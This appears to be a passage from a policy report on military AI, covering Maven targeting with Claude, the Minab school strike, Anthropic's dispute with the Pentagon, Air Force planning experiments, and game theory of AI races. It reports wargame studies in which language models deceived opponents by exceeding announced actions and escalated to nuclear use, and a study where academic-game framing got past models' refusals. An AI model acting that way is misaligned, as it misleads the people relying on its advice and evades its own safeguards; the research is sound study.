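Computer vision can find a truck in an image, but reading a report about who drives it takes a language model, which can also answer an analyst's questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that language models could take in thousands of computer vision detections and find patterns in them over time. He said they also helped analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action.

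Palantir's documents also describe more routine uses. Users can ask questions about documents they upload, build assistants that draw on their own unit's information, and look up the rules on what intelligence they may share with allies. Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets in Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could ask the combined system for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, and that after a strike the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Defense One reports that Claude did not directly recommend targets and mostly helped users coordinate Maven's other parts. Both accounts could be right if another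 program ranked the targets and Claude retrieved the ranking on request.

The evidence from Venezuela is thinner. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to the Brennan Center, or in February, according to CSIS. Press reports said the military used Claude in the operation. CSIS could say only that the military used it through an unspecified Palantir system, which is too little to judge whether the model made any difference.

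### How much faster

Most of the publicly available numbers on Maven come from people with a reason to praise it, and few come with an explanation of how they were measured.

| Figure | Source | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | American officials | How many of them planners could have prepared without Maven |
| About 20 people matching a targeting cell of some 2,000 | An assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS | Whether the result holds in a war |
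| Targeting ten times faster with computer vision, and a further five times with language models | An anonymous official, in Manson's book | What the official measured |
| About 80,000 users | CSIS's inference from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months | Whether the growth continued, and how many people use Maven regularly |
| $2.3 billion requested for fiscal year 2027 | Pentagon budget documents | How much is for Maven, since the sum also covers a second system, the Joint Fires Network |

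The first-day figure of 1,000 targets reflects preparation more than a pace the military could sustain. Planners had chosen those targets in advance, and aircraft and missiles were already in place. Officials told Terrill that Maven had helped them bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The rate therefore fell to roughly 330 a day after the first day, close to the average of about 340 over the 38 days. Even this lower rate depended on how many munitions the United States had and how well Iran could defend itself, which software cannot change. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it calculated the earlier limit.

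The Scarlet Dragon exercises are better evidence of a gain. In them, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that had handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about a hundredth of the staff. But this was before Palantir brought Claude to classified networks, so the largest documented reduction in staff from Maven came from computer vision, shared data and practice.

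A rough calculation suggests why a language model would add less. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Suppose a job took 100 hours, software speeds up only the gathering, and the anonymous official's two gains multiply.

| | Hours gathering data | Hours of analysis | Total | Share spent on analysis |
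|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Maven | 97 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Gathering is 10 times faster | 9.7 | 3 | 12.7 | 24% |
| Gathering is 50 times faster | 1.9 | 3 | 4.9 | 61% |

Computer vision shortens the job by 87 hours. The language model's fivefold gain then saves fewer than 8 more, because little gathering is left to speed up. Cukor was speaking loosely and the official may have meant something else by speed, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern in the last column. Once machines do the gathering quickly, human judgment takes up most of the remaining time, and a commander who wants to go faster has to cut the time spent on judgment.

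Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has made a much larger claim. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That leaves the planner about 14 seconds per strike, which is too little time to check a target's history, so someone else has to do it beforehand.

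### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other accounts put the toll at 175 or higher. Much of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation.

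The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By about 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer field and play markings. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a military facility in 2026. Staff loaded that entry into Maven with many others, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

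With Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Officials told reporters that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on the system and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault.

No public evidence shows that an AI model picked the school. According to Klare, officials told *The New York Times* in March that human error was a more likely cause of the strike than new technology. In *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, also attributed the strike to human error, but they thought AI tools had almost certainly played some part in preparing it. Sankar rejects the claim that CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven. Dario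 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

But overreliance on software can contribute to human error. An officer might skip a check, for example, because he expects the computer to do it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Klare quotes a researcher at Chatham House, another British think tank, who feared that it could turn a commander's approval into a formality.

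Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut by about 90 percent the Pentagon teams that worked to prevent civilian harm and looked for such mistakes. CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the school. It isn't clear that a review would have caught the error, but such reviews had become routine by then.

Independent investigators have been harsher than the Pentagon. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Officials said the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for months. In late November, *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, reported legal scholars' view that the United States had still not acknowledged the strike.

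The failure at Minab was partly a failure of data fusion. CENTCOM's version of Maven combined more than 150 sources, but the analyst's note from 2019 never reached the people who needed it. AI might have helped if it had been applied in the right place. After the strike, Palantir added software that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told reporters that it had already caught some anomalies. An army can use faster software to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets, and in the first days of the Iran war the United States mostly used it to strike more targets.

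### Whether the advantage comes from the model

The war shows that the United States can run a very large air campaign with Maven, but not how the campaign would have gone without a language model. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on, because Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than any large language model. A fair test would give the same staff the same targets with and without the model, but no such comparison is public.

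The nearest thing to a test came when the Pentagon removed Claude. In October Sankar said that other models had already replaced it, with no effect on operations. He has an interest in saying so, since Palantir advertises that its customers can change models freely. If he is right, Maven does not need Claude in particular. But the replacements were also language models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, so his claim doesn't show that Maven could work as well without a language model.

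Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for one decisive model. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), quoted in Defense One, Anthony King argues that writers on military AI have fetishized the technology and neglected how armies organize themselves around it. RUSI's analysts say that American and Israeli forces have used algorithms for years, and that what looked new in Iran was the scale and pace. They describe Maven as a platform that combines many tools, some of which use AI.

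The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the broadest version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studied earlier industrial revolutions and concluded that the country that gained most from a general-purpose technology was the one that spread it most widely through its economy, which was not always the leader in the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, for instance, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained more of the engineers who could put new machinery to work in many industries. Ding's evidence concerns economic growth over decades, so it applies to targeting only by analogy. But Maven fits the pattern, since the Pentagon started it in 2017, needed years to connect its data and train its staff, and was still spreading the system in 2026.

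The Marine Corps, for example, gave Maven to dozens of units in August 2025, Terrill reports, but they could use it only on one secret network. By the following summer some 5,500 Marines were using it in a month, and in October 2026 the service opened it to every command. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. But the larger project of connecting all the American services has gone slowly, for reasons that a better model would not fix. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding the effort, and that restrictive data rules and duplicated work were holding it back.

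However, language models can read the reports and messages that computer vision cannot, and much of the data that Maven collects is text. They also let an officer who can't write software build a new tool, which could speed up the slow process that Ding describes. The figures from Scarlet Dragon predate the better models of 2025 and 2026, so they aren't evidence that newer models add nothing, but nobody has yet shown publicly how much those models add.

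If organization matters more than the model, a lead in targeting is harder to copy than a lead in cyber tools. A Chinese developer can publish a model that matches an American one from half a year earlier, but an army can't download nine years of work connecting databases and training staff. T, the payoff from racing alone, may therefore last longer for a state that adopts AI well, but building a better model a few months before a rival does little to raise T. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to start organizing its data and training its staff early, and less reason to rush the development of frontier AI.

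The Iran war is also a poor guide to a war between great powers. The United States could strike hundreds of Iranian targets a day for weeks. Against a rival that could shoot down American drones, jam their signals and attack American data centers, Maven would have less data and American commanders would have fewer safe ways to act on it.

### How the war affects rivals' demand

Governments that watched the war cannot check the claims about Maven any better than the public can. They know that the United States struck 1,000 targets in a day and that its officials credit AI. A cautious defense ministry will plan as if the claims are true, because underrating a rival's weapon could do great harm. Such beliefs can drive policy even when they are wrong, as they did in Europe before 1914.

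*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition over AI because they demonstrate new capabilities and spread them. According to the paper, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. It treats the effect of faster competition on the likelihood of a great-power war as less certain, since that depends partly on whether the new technology favors attack or defense.

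Fast targeting probably favors attack, at least against an opponent whose forces stay in one place. The officials in the Minab investigation said that planners had looked for strikes that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond. A state that fears such an opening strike may conclude that waiting is dangerous, so its S, the payoff from restraining alone, falls. It can raise S without threatening anyone by moving its forces, hiding them or building shelters, all of which make a list of known targets less useful. But it may also buy its own targeting system, and a neighbor cannot know whether that system is for defense.

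NATO bought Maven for its military headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Germany and France, however, have not adopted it for their own forces. In April the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying it and said it was unthinkable to give a private company's employees access to a national military database. A Palantir executive answered that neither the company nor the American government could switch the system off remotely. RUSI's analysts expect the war to help European companies that sell alternatives. Distrust of the American product could therefore increase the number of systems like Maven.

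International talks on autonomous weapons have so far not covered Maven. Banner and Backbone reports that in November 2026 more than 100 states wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Russia blocked the mandate for negotiations, and the United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty. The talks concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A person still approves each strike that Maven proposes, so the treaty would not have applied to it, however little time that person had to decide.

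Maven would be hard to limit because the software that assigns missiles to targets also handles a unit's daily paperwork, and an inspector could not easily remove one function and leave the other. In arms control terms, Maven has low distinguishability and growing integration.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

As the use of Maven spread, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over how Claude could be used. Anthropic was the first developer of frontier AI to put its models on classified American networks, and in July 2025 it signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. During a renegotiation in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those restrictions and allow "any lawful use" of the model, but Anthropic refused.

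The Brennan Center says that Anthropic asked for new promises after hearing that the military had used Claude in the capture of Maduro. CSIS says instead that the Pentagon had already accepted the restrictions and wanted to remove them. The difference affects which side appears to have broken the deal, but both accounts give the same two uses that Anthropic would not permit.

On February 27, one day before the war began, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. The military therefore entered the war using a model that its leaders had just called a danger to national security. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, explained that the department had depended on one AI vendor and could not easily connect another to its classified systems, and he promised that this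 would not happen again.

On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using its products in Pentagon work. He acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the company won one case and lost the other.

In August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary. The court also held that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out about the use of AI (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

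On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation applies when "any person" may manipulate how a product works, and the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

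On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear its case, with support from Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former national security officials, who argued that the company's position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On November 18 the government asked the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

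Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to supply models for classified networks without waiting for the courts to rule. Some Google employees wrote to their chief executive urging him to refuse such work, as employees had in 2018, but this time the company went ahead.

### What one supplier can hold back

Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon by some months and caused it a good deal of trouble. If Sankar is right, the department had replaced Claude within about seven and a half months of the announcement. A supplier has leverage while it is the only one on a classified network, but this gives the customer a reason to find others. Each of Anthropic's competitors could expect another company to take the contract if it refused too. The companies were in something like the prisoner's dilemma that governments say they face, and a shared rule, whether from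 Congress or from an agreement among the companies, would have done more than one company's refusal. Even with such a rule, the Pentagon could run an open-weight model on its own computers without the developer's permission.

Anthropic's refusal did not cover targeting as such, and the military used Claude in the Iran war while the restrictions were in dispute. The competitors' agreements do not prove that the Pentagon now uses AI for the two purposes Anthropic ruled out. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though the Brennan Center points out that a commander can meet that standard without approving each shot.

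A supplier may also be unable to tell whether its customer respects the limits. When hackers used Claude in 2025, Anthropic could see what they were doing and close their accounts. It cannot see how Claude is used on a classified network, which would explain why Amodei did not know whether Claude had played a part at Minab. A company can still train a model to refuse a task, which works without inspection, but the appeals court in Washington called such training manipulation. If its ruling stands, a supplier that builds limits into a model risks losing its government business.

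A foreign government could use the dispute to judge how much restraint to expect from the United States. Seeing the Pentagon punish a company for refusing to let its model control autonomous weapons would probably lower its estimate of p, the chance that its rival will hold back. But it might also notice that a federal judge ruled against the US government and that former security officials supported the company. American officials looking for similar evidence about China would find it hard to name a Chinese company that has publicly refused its own army and then sued.

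## Military planning: staff experiments and simulated crises

Maven helps commanders find and strike targets. A planning staff works on the broader question of what a force should try to do, in what order and with which units. In the US Army's usual method, the staff first studies its orders, the terrain, the enemy and its own forces. It then drafts several courses of action, which must be feasible and different enough to give the commander a real choice. The staff tests them in a wargame, in which some officers play the enemy and both sides work through moves and replies to find where each plan fails. The staff compares the results, the commander chooses a plan, and the staff writes the orders.

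A language model could help with any of these steps by reading guidance and reference tables, drafting options, playing the enemy or writing up the orders. In November 2025, staff at US Space Command tried three AI tools while preparing the command's campaign order for 2026. They gathered doctrine and manuals for the tools to work from, then checked their output. Oxford (2026), in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*, quotes an organizer who called the process "AI generated, human curated", but reports no comparison with a plan people made alone.

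### The DASH experiments of 2025

The US Air Force did make such comparisons in 2025, in three Las Vegas experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers worked beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and built tools to help them with one kind of decision at a time. The first, in April, dealt with what the Air Force calls a "perceived actionable entity" (Edwards (2025), in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*), roughly anything a crew detects and may have to act on.

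DASH 2, held in July, tested software for choosing the best available weapon for each target. Six companies and one military team built tools, and the Air Force compared crews that had them with crews that did not. Major General Robert Claude said that the software took about 8 seconds to produce ten options, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's options would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of matching a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target in cloudy weather.

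The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favorable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options, which is hard to reconcile with the general's figures of ten against three. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is more than any commander can weigh. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time before a correction. At that rate, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and an officer would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000 at ten seconds each.

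In September, DASH 3 gave crews from the United States, Britain and Canada the harder task of drafting whole courses of action. They had an hour to work on several problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were valid.

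Those percentages compare the best of several tools with the human crews in general. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or explain in its account who judged the plans or what made one valid. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their usual training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The real networks and weapons data are classified, so everyone worked with unclassified approximations.

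People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. Under pressure, many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of it, errors that the best tools did not make. But the company behind the top tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. In a war, someone would have to do this preparation while the data kept changing.

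The controlled setting also left out much of what makes planning difficult. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organizers told crews about its effects, such as an airfield closing. DASH 3 is therefore poor evidence on whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake General Claude described from DASH 2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that a force can carry out.

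DASH 3 still supports the narrower claim that, with clean data and a well-defined problem, software can give a tired or inexperienced crew a usable first draft much sooner than the crew could write one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

### The trials of 2026 and the Pentagon's strategy

A later DASH experiment moved toward problems with no perfect answer, in which crews had to weigh trade-offs and act before the enemy did. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes changes to the rules of engagement partway through and a crew led by a member of the Space Force, but gives no scores. Such problems are harder to score because experts can disagree about which plan was best.

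The army tested its own system, COA-GPT, at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026. Its developers found that conveying a commander's intent to a machine was a major difficulty, so officers can draw on a shared map to show the software what they want. According to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the developers aim to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but they published no test results with this claim.

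During the African Lion 2026 exercise in Morocco, an American officer said that his headquarters, using Maven, had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target (CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026)). The officer's estimate compares one drill with his memory of past practice, so it is weaker evidence than DASH.

The armed forces also want AI to play the enemy. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Marines and others planned to fight an AI-controlled opponent in simulations with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The Air Force has asked companies for wargames in which AI agents represent every participant. Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said in November that the service would use the same tools to explore both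 the American side's options and the enemy's. He admitted that the service does not really know how to represent the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of real combat. He suggested that AI imitations of commanders might help (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

These projects fit the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the strategy says that speed wins and that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of moving imperfectly. In the game of restraint and racing, this means that S, the payoff from restraining alone, is worse than P, the payoff from a mutual race, including its mistakes. That ranking holds in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. The argument could therefore be right and still leave room for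 an agreement, because it does not address whether both sides would be better off moving slowly together.

The Pentagon may find it harder to adopt AI quickly than to decide to do so. The Cipher Brief complains that the funding did not match the strategy. It quotes Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, who thinks the main obstacle is turning prototypes into tools that people trust in operations. Most military AI systems also need a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

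### What is known about China

Much less is public about how China's armed forces use language models for planning. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model to process intelligence and support operational decisions. About a year later, Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Both reports relied on researchers' own written accounts of their prototypes, and neither showed that a Chinese headquarters uses such a tool for planning.

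There is some evidence of wider adoption. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, which found that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek in modernizing its healthcare system. Running a hospital is very different from planning a campaign, so this shows only that the military is willing to use the model. In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI, but they were assessing the whole country, not its planning staffs. Carlos Perez, a security analyst, told The Cipher Brief that China also has unreleased models and that outsiders know little about their capabilities.

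The public evidence therefore supports the claim that Chinese researchers are building such tools, but there is little evidence of whether commanders use them or how well they work. Both the Chinese claim of 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds and the US Air Force's figures from DASH come from people with a reason to make impressive claims, and planners in the other country cannot repeat the tests.

### Language models in nuclear crisis games

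DASH measured whether software could plan a task that someone had already set. A government also needs to know how a model would handle a crisis in which the main question is whether to fight at all. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models run imaginary countries and found that several tended to escalate. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

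Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models over longer crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from one by the strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, and the rest rose from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's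 capital and cities. Payne gave the models descriptions of the options but not their numerical scores. Once a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would push it further up the ladder.

The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level, counting a game against itself as two.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
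|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. That figure is an upper limit on actual use because higher levels include threats, so a model that threatened cities without firing a weapon would count. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

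No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting positions, which they did 6.9 percent of the time. Nuclear threats seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

The models also deceived one another. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust. Once its actions reached the middle of the escalation ladder or above, they usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall and sometimes went beyond them at every level of the ladder, so its opponents could not tell which announcements were reliable.

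GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had deadlines. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game to the other models. With one, it won 75 percent of its games, and the median of its highest moves rose from moving tactical weapons forward to somewhere between threatening cities and giving a final warning. Payne suspects that training had made it avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override this. He cannot isolate the effect of the deadlines, because the scenarios that had them also described different and often graver dangers.

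### From the game to a commander's adviser

The rules help explain the results. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. The score counted territory and military strength but not lives. Some scenarios nearly required force. In one, the players read that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." A model that never conceded under such rules may have been playing well. No people played the same game for comparison. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

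Framing also affects whether a model will answer at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when researchers asked them outright whether to launch, but all nine models in the study made a choice when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. We therefore can't infer from a refusal in one setting that a model will show restraint in another, or from a willingness to launch in a game that it would advise a president to do so.

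Models play the leader in these games, but armed forces use them as assistants. An adviser's effect depends on who hears the advice. A commander might ignore a reckless suggestion, or might pick the second most aggressive of five options because it looks moderate beside the first. Testing this would mean putting experienced officers through the same crisis with and without a model's advice and comparing their decisions. Until someone does, the games are useful mainly as a warning about testing. They show that a model can look restrained over many turns and then act very differently when time is short, so a military that tests its planning tools only in calm conditions could miss how they behave under time pressure.

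### Speed that a rival cannot see

Time is short in a crisis partly because each side can act quickly. Suppose a crisis begins for two states at the same moment. Each staff needs 19 minutes to draft a plan, like the crews in DASH 3, and the rival's forces can strike 11 minutes after its plan is ready (a figure assumed for this example). If software cuts a staff's planning to one minute, the leaders' time changes as follows.

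| Time the state's leader has before the rival can strike | The rival plans in 19 minutes | The rival plans in 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| **The state plans in 19 minutes** | 11 minutes | The plan is 7 minutes late |
| **The state plans in 1 minute** | 29 minutes | 11 minutes |

The state gains 18 minutes by planning quickly, whatever its rival does. But if both plan quickly, each leader again has 11 minutes, and people have had less time to check the plans. If less checking makes the crisis more dangerous, both states are worse off than if they had planned slowly, and the choice is a prisoner's dilemma.

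Faster planning first puts pressure on restraint by raising T, the payoff from racing alone (lower left of the table), in any crisis where the first blow matters. A leader with 29 minutes can use them to think or talk, but can also strike before the other side has a plan. Faster planning also lowers S, the payoff from showing restraint while the other side races (upper right), since the restrained state may be struck before it has a plan of its own.

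The second pressure comes from secrecy. Satellite images can show how many bombers a rival has, but not how quickly its staff can plan. Neither side knows which column of the table describes its situation, so a cautious government prepares for a fast rival even if its actual rival is slow. Pledges to keep a person in charge of military decisions do not remove this pressure, because they do not specify how long that person will have to decide.

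In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn that faster decisions can lead to spirals of escalation. They also argue that a state is less likely to attack first if it believes it will have time to respond to a rival's advance. They propose measuring how much computing power a country can devote to running AI models and how quickly it could redirect that power in an emergency. These measurements might help rivals judge each other's capacity, but not how fast a particular headquarters makes decisions.

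The same paper adds that rivals may differ in how far ahead they can plan. Some military moves look attractive at first and backfire only several decisions later. If a move backfires at the eighth decision, a planner who can see eight decisions ahead will avoid it, but one who can see only seven will not. A small improvement in foresight could then have a large effect, and neither side would know in advance which of them had it. The idea is plausible, but DASH did not test it, and a real enemy's choices are much harder to foresee than moves in a board game.

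### Whether better analysis could prevent mistakes

States also go to war because they misjudge each other, and AI might help them do so less often. Pruet and colleagues point out that a government with a poor picture of its rival may fear the worst and attack first, which is one reason arms control agreements have included transparency measures. A model that sorted evidence well could show that a suspicious troop movement was a routine exercise. It could also draft more diplomatic options than a tired staff would think of. OpenAI sells models to the Pentagon and stands to gain from this argument, but the paper also includes the counterargument that a clearer view of a rival's weaknesses could persuade a government that it would win.

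In Payne's games, good analysis helped only when the model acted on it. In one game, Claude recognized that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it saw that a spiral was under way but escalated anyway to avoid looking weak. Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it still predicted restraint and lost.

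Models may also misjudge how a foreign leader thinks. Niewood wants wargames to reflect how China might use technology and fight differently from the United States. But according to Payne's summary, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. A simulated Chinese commander who reasons like an American one, or as American books about China would predict, could make a staff more confident in a mistaken view.

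Faster planning is most likely to support restraint when leaders can safely wait before acting. If a state's missiles and communications would survive a first strike, a late plan is a setback but not a catastrophe, so its leader can use the minutes that software saves to check the evidence or call the rival government. A government can protect its missiles and communications from a first strike without knowing how fast its rival plans.

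## Game models of an AI race between states

The game of restraint and racing takes its payoffs as given. Researchers have built other models to explain where the payoffs come from and whether racing serves a state's own interests. Most of these models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. A few researchers think AGI has already arrived, but superintelligence is still a prediction. Armies use much more limited systems, so a result about superintelligence may not hold for a program that finds software flaws or drafts a strike plan.

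### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of this work starts from. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

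A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival wins instead. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the trailing team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff, because success is worth 1. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the trailing team expects s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

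s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e).

Subtracting s from both sides leaves −Δ ≤ −se, which is the same as

s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. A lead of 0.2 produces these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
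| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. They show how a leading state that would prefer to be careful gives up precautions when a rival is close behind and losing would be damaging.

States can have high enmity in this sense without hating each other. On any scale of payoffs,

e = (own success − rival's success) / (own success − disaster).

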